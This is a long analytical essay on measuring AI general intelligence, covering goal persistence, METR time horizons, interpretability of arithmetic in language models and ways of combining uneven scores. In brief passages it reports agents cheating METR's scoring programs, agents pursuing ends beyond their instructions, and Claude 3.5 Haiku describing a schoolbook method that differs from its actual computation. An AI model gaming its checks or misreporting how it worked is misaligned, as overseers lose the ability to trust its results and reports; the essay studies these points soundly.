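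Slow training can also produce a system that learns quickly afterwards. Astra needed an enormous amount of data before its first ARC-AGI-3 game, but then it usually learned each level in fewer moves than the median player. For finding problem-solving steps, this kind of in-context learning matters most, because someone with an unusual problem can rarely supply more than a few examples. It is still unclear how far it extends beyond the kinds of problem a model was trained on. A direct test would be to train a model on only as much text as a well-read person could get through, then see whether it could learn one of these games in a similar number of moves.

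## Testing whether a model holds a goal through long work

Most people finish an ARC-AGI-3 game in a few minutes, and the way to win doesn't change halfway through. Moving house takes weeks, and someone has to remember the budget while negotiating with a moving company, give up plans that no longer make sense, and notice in time that nobody has told the school about the move. Learning a game quickly is weak evidence that a system could do this, so long work needs its own tests.

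### Four things people mean by having a goal

People who say a language model has no goals of its own, or can't stick to one, may mean that it lacks one of four abilities.

- *Accepting a goal* is working towards whatever end a person sets. If someone asks for the cheapest way to move to Leeds, the system compares prices and doesn't recommend the most comfortable option.
- *Forming subgoals* is finding smaller ends that serve the main one. The landlord wants a guarantor, so the system sets out to find one, although the user never mentioned guarantors.
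- *Keeping to the goal* is still pursuing it many steps later. After two hundred emails, the system turns down a generous discount on a packing service because the move would be cheaper without it.
- *Originating a goal* is adopting an end that serves nobody's instruction. For example, a system with no request to work on might decide to learn the history of Leeds.

Instruction training largely gave models the first ability. The second and fourth are easy to confuse when an instruction is broad. Suppose someone tells an assistant to look after her father for a week, and the assistant phones a doctor because he has stopped eating. Nobody asked for the call, but it serves the instruction, so it is a subgoal. When an instruction is broader, more of the work is finding subgoals.

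### Whether a general intelligence must originate goals

In a survey, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, list autonomous, goal-driven learning and action among the features of AGI on which researchers almost all agree. Will Conner turns a similar requirement into an objection on Daily Nous:

1. A generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in new situations and pursue them adaptively.
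2. Language models lack the agency and autonomy to do this.
3. Therefore language models aren't generally intelligent.

Conner adds that if the first premise is right, they could never be, even in principle. He offers this as a plausible view that some experts hold and doesn't claim to have proved it.

Chen and colleagues accept much of the second premise. They say present models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, and even programming agents typically start work only when a user gives them a task. But they reject the first premise, arguing that the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately but only when asked, would be intelligent without initiating anything. They add that people are both intelligent and autonomous, which makes the two easy to confuse, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility rather than intelligence. Conner thinks these remarks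 barely address the objection. He also points out that autonomy could be necessary for general intelligence without being part of what intelligence is.

Chen and colleagues are right that a system can be general without originating goals. Suppose a woman moving to the awkward city of the earlier example has a perfect oracle. She asks how to satisfy a landlord who wants a local guarantor, and the oracle suggests paying several months' rent in advance. The landlord refuses, so she asks again, and it suggests a sublet. She could do the same with any goal she can put into words, so the oracle serves as wide a range of goals as she has. It also finds varied steps, because the usual ones don't work in that city. The oracle therefore meets both parts of the criterion, even though she supplies every goal.

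The woman still has to remember what she wants, see that the landlord's refusal matters, and decide what to ask the oracle next. The example therefore gives no reason to think that a system that does these things badly could arrange the move alone. It also assumes that the oracle's answers are accurate, which is a large part of what critics dispute about real models.

Conner could mean either subgoals or final ends by "new goals." If he means subgoals, his first premise is right, because a system that can't form them will get stuck as soon as a standard plan fails. But then the second premise has to be tested by experiment, and it is hard to see why models should be incapable in principle of forming subgoals. If he means final ends, he is asking for more than the criterion requires. The criterion also counts ends that a person can set for the system, just as we consider a good secretary intelligent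 even if she never proposes a project of her own.

The harness is also part of the reason a model waits for a prompt. A developer could write a program that asks a model every hour what needs doing, and the model would then start work without a user. Its choice of task would still depend on its training and the wording of the question, but people's choices have causes too. Agents have sometimes pursued ends beyond their instructions, but this doesn't establish that they have goals of their own, because a badly chosen subgoal or imitation of the training text could produce the same behaviour.

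### Turning a loose problem into a definite one

Herbert Roitblat locates the missing ability earlier in the work, before anyone types a prompt. The argument of Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, goes roughly like this:

1. A general intelligence must handle the full range of problems that people handle, from framing a problem to checking the solution.
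2. Many of these problems are *ill-structured*. Nobody has defined the possible moves or what would count as a solution.
3. AI has succeeded with such problems only after people turned them into *well-structured* ones, with a definite test for a solution and a definite set of moves.
4. Framing the problem is the hardest part, so most of the intelligence in the result is human.
5. Therefore current models aren't generally intelligent.

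Roitblat calls this dependence *anthropogenic debt*. He compares a model to a marathon runner who drives to within a few feet of the finish line and then walks across it.

Roitblat's best illustration is a puzzle about a chessboard. Someone cuts off two diagonally opposite corners, which leaves 62 squares, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover them. A solver could try one arrangement after another for a very long time. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one of each, so the dominoes can't cover the board. The same reasoning works for a board of any size, whereas a search would have to start again for each size. He argues that current models can follow either approach if it is built into them but can't switch from one to the other, and that they know this trick only because people have written about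 it.

Part of the argument rests on a list that credits people with seventeen contributions and the machine with only one, adjusting its parameters. Most of the seventeen are decisions about how to build the model, such as the number of layers. These don't count for much, because no person designed her own brain either. The machine's one entry describes training. A finished model's weights stay fixed while it works on a request, so whatever it contributes then must be something else.

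Of these entries, only the choice of problem and the prompt bear on the criterion, because people supply them again for every job. Roitblat gives an example of how much human work a prompt can hide. In a 2024 study of medical diagnosis, Goh and colleagues compared doctors who could use a language model with the model "alone". The researchers had spent a long time refining the prompt for the model alone, while the doctors wrote theirs in a few minutes. Roitblat concludes that the experiment compared the researchers' prompt with the doctors' prompts. Better prompting helped GPT-5 only a little on GDPval, so the effect isn't always large.

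His claim that models can't change their approach now looks too strong. In the maze described earlier, GPT-6 Astra changed its methods as new obstacles appeared. But somebody else had set the goal of reaching the exit. To find out whether agents still depend on people to frame the problem, we need to compare their work on fully specified tasks with their work on loosely specified ones. The best-known measurements of long work mostly use fully specified tasks.

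### How METR computes a time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. It defines length as the time a skilled person needs, whatever time the model takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt each task as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 1 hour and another 4, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours.
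2. The model attempts each task six times in a harness, and a program scores the attempts. Reviewers look for attempts that cheated the scoring program, since an agent that does this has replaced the goal with an easier one.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
4. It picks a success rate, usually 50%, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses that rate. This length is the model's *time horizon*.

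The curve is logistic in the logarithm of time, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the chance that the model completes it, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2.

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two points imply that b is about 0.58 and determine the rest of the curve.

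| Human time for the task | Implied chance that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, and an 80% success rate is still too low for many purposes. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) says that some work is worth automating only at 98% or more. The same curve reaches 98% at a task length of about 22 seconds. This extrapolation is unreliable, but it shows how little we can learn from the 50% horizon about work that has to be right.

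The curve is also much flatter than a constant error rate would make it. If Opus 4.5 had failed only through mistakes made at a constant rate per hour of work, its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. The actual figure of 27 minutes suggests that some fairly short tasks were difficult for reasons unrelated to their length. METR's results for GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the same suite, suggest the same. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

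A time horizon is only indirect evidence that a model can keep to a goal. A task that takes a person five hours may take a model much less time, partly because the model often writes in one go a program that a person would build by trial and error. The model then has fewer steps in which to lose track of the goal. However, METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical task of several hours is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes another fault and the solver has to remember what has already failed. Success at such a task requires subgoals and some persistence.

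### Recent values, and why the longest ones are unreliable

The horizons have grown very quickly. The figures below are from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), except the one for Claude Opus 4.5, which is from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). They are based on METR's later, larger set of tasks, so they differ slightly from the original values.

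| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last values are much less certain than the first. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is about 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the length at which a model succeeds half the time, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds that there are few long tasks and that the times given for humans to complete them are more often guesses than measurements.

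When Claude Mythos Preview did better still in spring 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder reported that this was because only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. By the sampling formula given earlier, a model that completes all five could still have a failure rate of 45% on tasks of that length.

The 80% horizon has a different weakness. METR fits one curve with two adjustable numbers to all the results, so it can't estimate the 80% point separately from the 50% point. If a new model does better on very long tasks and exactly as well on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter. It can then cross 80% at a shorter length, so the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has improved. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks at each length, with almost none of them faulty.

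*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR in November 2026, reports results from a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats The Information's account of these results, which is that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These third-hand figures are good enough for a rough idea of scale, but not for comparing models.

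In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin doubts that the measurements mean much at all, arguing that METR timed too few people and drew them from its own circle. In response to worries about the human times, METR says its tasks range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so errors in the times hardly change the rate of growth. That supports the trend, but the value for a particular model could still be wrong. METR also concedes that a consistent error in the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

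Witkin's other complaint matters more for judging generality, and METR had already listed the facts behind it. A program can score every task, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish a single mistake severely. By contrast, someone moving house who pays the deposit to the wrong landlord loses the money.

### Other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When it applied the same method elsewhere, it found similar horizons for mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. If that ratio held for Claude Opus 4.5, its horizon of nearly five hours would shrink to between three and seven minutes. METR attributes the difference partly to poor perception. A model that can't see which button is greyed out will fail at an errand on a website even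 if it remembers the goal throughout, so this gap is evidence about vision more than about goals.

OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of real freelance programming jobs with the prices that clients paid. This is puzzling because expensive jobs should take longer, and models should fail at them more often. METR's note reports that its author still doesn't know why they don't. Prices also reflect urgency and bargaining, which may hide the effect of length, or length may matter less in this kind of work than METR's curve suggests.

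Running a small business tests persistence more directly, because the aim of making a profit stays the same while customers keep asking for things that would defeat it. When Anthropic let a Claude model run a small vending business in 2025, the model made some very poor commercial decisions. It had probably had little or no training for such work, and training might correct its tendency to give in too easily to customers. The case is too old to count against the models of late 2026, but it shows a kind of failure that a test suite without customers can't detect.

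*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates how often agents finished tasks from OpenAI researchers' own work without help.

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long. The task length they could handle at March's level of success had therefore more than doubled in seven months.

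Even so, these agents had a 50% horizon of only roughly two to four hours, compared with about a week on METR's new suite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that benchmarks badly overstate what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. He is right that the horizons differ enormously, but some of the difference comes from how people count the hours. METR's contractors start with no knowledge of the project, so they need longer than an OpenAI researcher would for the same job, and METR says this probably makes its times too high. Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends on the 80% horizon between June and October, and the table shows no slowdown at lower success rates.

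The kind of work affected success more than its length did. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Some of this gap may be because monitoring tasks are shorter, but going from two-to-four-hour tasks to tasks twice as long lowered success by only 11 points, so length would have to differ a great deal to explain a gap of 54 points. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents still have trouble with planning experiments and research judgement, and that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

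### Whether agents still need people to frame the problem

METR's new suite includes some tasks of the sort Roitblat has in mind. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. This requires turning a vague question about what a system can do into definite tasks and a way to mark them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

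The first result supports Roitblat quite strongly, because the whole task was to turn a loose problem into a well-structured one. The evidence would be stronger with a human comparison, because METR's staff are experts in designing evaluations and might also have rejected most designs from a competent programmer who had never written an evaluation.

An agent could also do all the engineering and still fail at the research. Suppose two researchers give it the question behind a paper they haven't published. It writes the code, runs the experiments and sends them a report without any help, but they reject its answer because the experiments don't address their question. The agent has set and completed a long series of subgoals without working out what would count as a good answer, even though people chose the question for it. A tester would need many such cases to estimate a success rate, and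 would need independent judges because researchers who have answered a question themselves may be hard to please.

At the companies that build these models, people still do most of the framing. METR spent eleven weeks studying research at Anthropic and found that human researchers remain in control and use the models mainly as research assistants, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Users of the company's best internal model said they were about twelve times as productive with it. This figure comes from informal polls and interviews, so it may well be too high. Even if it is accurate, it describes people and models working together.

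Roitblat's third premise still describes current agents fairly well when the problem is very loosely defined, but poorly when someone has stated the aim and left the method open, because agents now find many of the subgoals themselves. Most work lies between these cases, and goals also change along the way. Lee points out that people in real workplaces often don't know at first what needs doing, and may disagree afterwards about whether it was done well. Keeping to a goal then includes asking people what they want as circumstances change, such as when the flat a client hoped to get is no longer available. According to METR's note, none of the tasks it had used up to January 2026 involved such exchanges with a person.

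A tester could measure how much an agent depends on people's framing by setting the same job in three forms: a full specification with a marking scheme, a single sentence stating the aim, and the same sentence plus a client who answers questions but changes her mind once. Experienced professionals would also attempt all three, and the same judges would mark everyone's work without knowing who had done it. If the agent did well only with the full specification, while the professionals did almost as well with the single sentence, the agent must have been relying on the specification for a large part of the job.

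## Looking inside the model for general methods

A test of behaviour can't always distinguish a system that works out its answers from one that stored them in advance. The extreme case is the look-up table described earlier, which Tim Maudlin used on Daily Nous in 2026 to argue against the *Nature* comment. Maudlin cares how a system produces its answers because he thinks this affects whether we have reason to call it intelligent. He argues that we credit other people with intelligence partly because we think they reach their answers much as we do, and that we lack this reason with a computer.

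Another commenter asked whether good performance alone could ever be enough to count a machine as intelligent if it worked very differently from people. Maudlin said no. He also thought it didn't matter that the table would be larger than the visible universe, since the example only has to show that an unintelligent system could give the right outputs. He added that language models prove such a system can be much smaller.

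That last remark assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute. Size also matters more than Maudlin allows once we ask how a real model works. A table covering prompts of just 20 tokens, with only ten sensible choices for each token, would need 10^20 rows. That is over ten billion rows for every weight in a model with 8 billion weights. Rothschild (2024) similarly argues in *Language and Thought* that there isn't enough text in the world for models to work mainly by repeating it, and that choosing which stored passage answers a new question would itself take difficult inference.

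A model could still store a table of answers for a narrow task. For example, there are only about half a million additions of whole numbers with answers below 1,000. Researchers have to look inside a model to find out whether it has stored them.

### Whether the training objective explains everything

Vannacci's reply to the *Nature* comment suggests that there is little left to find inside language models. He objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as black boxes and compare their outputs. He says that nobody fully understands how the human mind works, whereas engineers built language models and know their operating principle, the statistical optimisation of token prediction. He would accept a claim of AGI only on evidence that this known mechanism can't fully explain what the system does.

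No machine could meet that standard. Arithmetic on a language model's weights accounts for everything the model does, and would still do so however intelligent the model became. Physics and chemistry presumably account for everything a brain does, too, but if neuroscientists fully explained the brain, we wouldn't conclude that people had never been intelligent.

The training objective also does not determine what the model learned. Training makes "158" more probable after the prompt "226 − 68 =", but the model could achieve this with a stored answer, a set of rough rules or proper subtraction. Rothschild points out that people might have expected a system trained on next-token prediction to pick up some grammar and stay roughly on topic. Language models' jokes and complex reasoning shocked people both inside and outside AI. If the objective were enough to explain these abilities, somebody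 should have been able to predict them from it.

Vannacci is right that researchers can read and change every number in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. This important difference helps his opponents' case as much as his own.

### What the universality proofs prove

Some mathematical results seem to settle the question without anyone looking inside a model. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* cites two papers on what transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can do in principle. According to the post, the first shows that a transformer with a chain of thought can reason generally, and the second shows this for language models in particular.

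Proofs of this kind usually show how the network can imitate a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer that can run any program. The network writes down the state of the machine's memory, reads back what it has written, then works out the next state and writes that down. With enough steps, it can compute anything a computer can.

This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The proofs also tend to assume that the chain can be as long as necessary and contains no mistakes. Real models can only produce chains of limited length, and their small errors add up, as the puzzle tests showed.

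A model that could carry out any program perfectly would still need a program. For example, someone whose landlord wants a local guarantor has no procedure to follow and must first find one. The post therefore concludes only that we can't dismiss general reasoning in language models as impossible.

### Rules of thumb or one algorithm

Interpretability research tries to identify the method a trained model uses. A model passes its input through a series of layers, which contain thousands of *neurons*, units that each produce a number. Researchers can record these numbers, replace some of them, and see whether the model's answer changes.

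Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with four models, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They ran a model on another problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and saved the output of one component. They then ran the model on the first problem, replacing that component's output with the saved one. If the right answer became much less probable, the component mattered. In the middle and later layers of one model, Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for correct arithmetic.

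Most of these neurons follow simple rules of thumb, or heuristics. One responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each rule is too rough to give the answer alone, but several together can single it out. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, a second raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165. Then 158 is the only number whose score is raised by all three.

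To check that the rules produced the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and generally fell less on other problems. In snapshots from the training of another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage they examined, so the rules hadn't replaced a better method late in training.

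Nikankin and colleagues conclude that these models neither memorise the answers nor use a proper algorithm. However, they chose the types of rule themselves, and a person looking for simple patterns may miss other kinds. They also note that their models treat a number such as 226 as a single token. A model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied two of the same models and a close relative of a third, and found something more like a single algorithm. In their account, a model represents a number as a position on several dials, plus a position on a line for its overall size. On a dial with period T, the number a sits at the angle

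2πa / T

On a dial with period T, adding the angles for a and b gives the angle for their sum, 2π(a + b) / T. The main dials have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 36 + 59, the 10-dial starts at 6, moves forward nine places and stops at 5, while the 100-dial goes from 36 to 95. Researchers call this the Clock algorithm.

To test it, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the model GPT-J one sum, then inserted the internal state it had produced for a number in a second sum. This raised the score of the second sum's answer by 8.34. When they instead inserted a state calculated from the dial formula, the score rose by 7.21, so the formula captures most of what the model uses. But they couldn't isolate the operation that combines two dial positions into one, and they say the model may also use methods other than the Clock.

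The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. A neuron that reads the 10-dial would respond to all sums ending in a certain digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would probably classify as a rule of thumb. They had already argued that such repeating patterns are only part of the mechanism. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats the question as open.

For judging generality, how far the method extends matters more than whether we call it an algorithm. The column addition that children learn works for numbers of any length. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested numbers below 100, and GPT-J's representation changes abruptly at 100. GPT-J's method, though fairly elegant, may therefore work only within a limited range.

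### The same rules in other settings

A rule of thumb is more useful if the model can apply it to problems that look different. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a good example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million *features*, which are easier to interpret than neurons because many correspond to a recognisable idea.

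To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, and the other computed that it ended in 5, because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in text with no visible sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998.

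Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested such reuse more systematically in three small Llama models. They wrote each calculation in symbols, in Python code and as a word problem. Accuracy varied greatly with the form. For example, Llama-3-8B got 97% of multiplications right in code but only 65% in words. Still, a small set of the most important neurons was the same in all three forms.

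The researchers then took problems that the model had solved in code or words but failed in symbols, and copied the shared neurons' outputs from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the additions and subtractions. Copying the outputs of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures came mostly from the state of the shared neurons, not from the model using a separate method for each form.

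This evidence is weaker than it looks because many of the copied neurons are in layers where a simple classifier can already extract the answer. Copying them may just have transferred the answer from the successful run to the failed one. In that case, the model outputs the answer in the same way for all three forms, but may not compute it in entirely the same way.

### Finding and changing an intermediate answer

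Lindsey and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps in how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a geography question. They gave it an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin.

The researchers found features for Texas that were active between the question and the answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features. They then asked the same question about Oakland, identified the features for California, and replaced the Texas features in the original run with these. The model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A model that had only memorised the sentence about Dallas wouldn't have changed its answer in this way. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model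 was using both routes.

A similar experiment found signs of planning. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active, and they influenced the words that led up to the rhyme. When the researchers inserted a planned word of their own in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. This is a very small example of choosing a goal and finding steps that lead to it.

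These experiments show that a model can take such steps, but not how often it does. Lindsey and colleagues say their tools give satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The tools may work best where the model's method is tidy. Claude 3.5 Haiku also dates from October 2024, and this report has no comparable evidence on the much stronger models that did well on ARC-AGI-3.

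### Answers and procedures in the training text

The training documents that a model depends on may also show whether its method is general. Suppose a model is asked for the slope of the line through (1, 2) and (3, 8). One document might contain this exact problem with its answer, 3. Another might use different numbers to explain that the slope is the change in height divided by the change in horizontal distance. The model is recalling an answer if it depends mainly on the first document, but it has learned a procedure that works for other lines if it depends on the second.

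*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that models reason using procedures learned from their pretraining text. This fits the arithmetic experiments, which found reusable rules instead of stored answers. It also suggests that a model may have difficulty when no document in that text shows anything like the procedure it needs.

Models can also use procedures that they receive after training. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) describes a store of procedures taken from earlier solutions. Reasoning models got better results in mathematics, science and programming when they could retrieve these procedures while they worked. This shows that models can apply a written method to a new problem. It is weaker evidence that they could have found the method without help, and it does not show what they had learned in training.

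### Why the written steps may not be the real ones

The steps a reasoning model writes out may differ from those that produced its answer, so reading them doesn't replace inspecting the model's computation. After Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done it. It described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. When they traced the computation for that same conversation, they found the two paths described above, one for the rough estimate and one for the last digit.

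This measurement covers a single case, so it doesn't show how often models explain themselves falsely. But the reason for the mismatch could easily apply elsewhere. The model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, and it learned to add through separate adjustments to its weights. Nothing forced its explanation to match its method. Training on checkable answers needn't do so either, since a reward like DeepSeek's doesn't depend on how the model reaches its answer.

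A chain of thought, unlike the explanation in this example, can be part of the computation, because the model writes it before the answer and can read it back. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it couldn't keep its reasoning, so the written reasoning must have helped. It could still be incomplete, just as a mathematician's notes may be essential to her proof without recording how she thought of it.

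We can test a written step the way the researchers tested the Texas features, by changing it. Suppose a model compares two flats and writes that one costs £900 a month. Someone edits this to £1,900 and lets the model continue. If it still recommends that flat as the cheaper one, the written price probably had little effect on its choice.

A model's actions are better evidence of how it solves a problem than its descriptions are. The programs Astra wrote in the maze test ran, so they were real steps, regardless of what its chain of thought left out.

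### Whether many local rules could be enough

A system made entirely of local rules could meet the criterion on variety of steps, because the criterion concerns which steps a system can find and combine and doesn't require a single general method. Twenty rules that can be applied in any order, with repeats allowed, give 20^5, or 3.2 million, sequences of five. Most would be useless, but the useful ones could still far outnumber the rules.

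This works only if the result of one rule can serve as the input to another. The look-up table fails because its entries never interact, and it can't answer a question its makers left out. Claude 3.5 Haiku does combine steps in this way in at least a few cases. It used Texas to reach Austin, and when asked for (4 + 5) × 3, it used 9 as an intermediate result instead of giving it as the answer. The variety of the model's steps doesn't depend on whether people think the same way. Maudlin could object that they don't, and that may matter for whether the model is intelligent in his sense.

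The system must also select suitable rules for an unfamiliar problem, but there is much less internal evidence that models can do this. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how the model recognises that a journal citation or a table of measurements calls for addition. For now, the best evidence that models can select rules well is their behaviour in unfamiliar games and on other new problems.

The number of rules can also make a model's steps look more varied than they are. By the test adopted earlier, two sets of steps are different if an obstacle to one leaves the other possible. Switching off one type of arithmetic rule left about two-thirds of the answers correct, so the other rules could partly make up for it. But all the rules contribute to the same answer at the same time, and the model doesn't switch to another when one fails. Thousands of subtraction neurons may therefore amount to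 only one or two ways of subtracting.

People also rely on local rules. Many have memorised the sums of single digits, as Claude 3.5 Haiku has, and someone who has to answer 36 + 59 immediately may well start from 36 + 60. In the arithmetic experiments, the models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought, so they should be compared with people who have to do the same. With paper, a person can switch to column addition, which works for much longer numbers, and a model can also write this out in a chain of thought, though it may make mistakes.

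The experiments support the claim that fairly small models have only a collection of tricks for quick arithmetic. The claim that people have general methods instead is mostly a guess, because nobody has traced neuron by neuron how a person subtracts 68 from 226.

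## Turning uneven results into a judgement

A system that combines many local rules will probably do very well where its rules fit and badly where they don't. Language models do have an *uneven profile*, which many writers call jaggedness. They are far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, so anyone judging whether they are general must decide how much the weak results should count.

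### Combining the scores

Suppose two models attempt four kinds of task. The first completes 95% of writing tasks, 90% of mathematics tasks, 90% of programming tasks, and 10% of tasks that depend on remembering last week's work. The second completes 70% of each kind.

| Rule | Uneven model | Even model |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Geometric mean | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 |

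The arithmetic mean is the sum of the four scores divided by four. It lets a high score offset a low one, so it suits the view that generality is average success over the whole range. It is a good choice for a user who brings one task at a time and is equally likely to bring any of the four kinds.

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the scores. It suits the view that a general system's abilities have to work together. If a job includes one task of each kind and successes are independent, the uneven model's chance of finishing it is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.10, or about 8%. The even model's chance is 0.70^4, or 24%.

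If we judge a system by its lowest score, we treat it as only as general as its weakest ability. The uneven model could then become perfect at the other three kinds of task without raising its overall score.

Fares Fourati, in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts these rules into one family:

M(p) = ((s1^p + s2^p + … + sn^p) / n)^(1/p)

where s1 to sn are the scores and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, M is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the minimum. Fourati thinks that a general system can't have a critical weakness, so he averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1. He applies this to the ten human abilities on which Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5. The arithmetic mean of the scores he uses is 58%, but his measure gives only 24%.

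That result depends heavily on how Fourati treats a zero. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero too. To avoid this, he replaces zeros with one in a million and gets a geometric mean of 16%. Replacing them with one in a thousand would give about 31%, and one in a billion about 8%.

The strict rules also depend on how finely someone divides the tasks. GPT-5's score for on-the-spot reasoning is 70%, but the geometric mean of the five parts of that ability is about 5%, because one part is zero. Anyone would score zero on something if the divisions were fine enough, since most people can't read Finnish or tune a piano. The arithmetic mean depends on the divisions too. If writing, mathematics and programming count as one kind of task instead of three, the uneven model's mean falls from 0.71 to 0.51.

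The criterion of variety adopted earlier suggests counting the kinds of task at which a model reaches minimum competence. The uneven model passes three kinds whether the minimum is 0.6 or 0.8, while the even model passes all four at 0.6 and none at 0.8. The right minimum varies with the task. A 70% success rate may be plenty for suggesting birthday presents, but it is far too low for calculating drug doses. A judge should therefore set a minimum for each kind of task before looking at the scores, and publish the whole profile.

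### An argument against any single scale

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that the search for one correct rule is hopeless. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. General intelligence is the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments.
2. There are very many kinds of goal and environment, and any way of sorting and weighting them is partly arbitrary.
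3. So general intelligence is a matter of degree in many dimensions, with no non-arbitrary single scale and no definite threshold.
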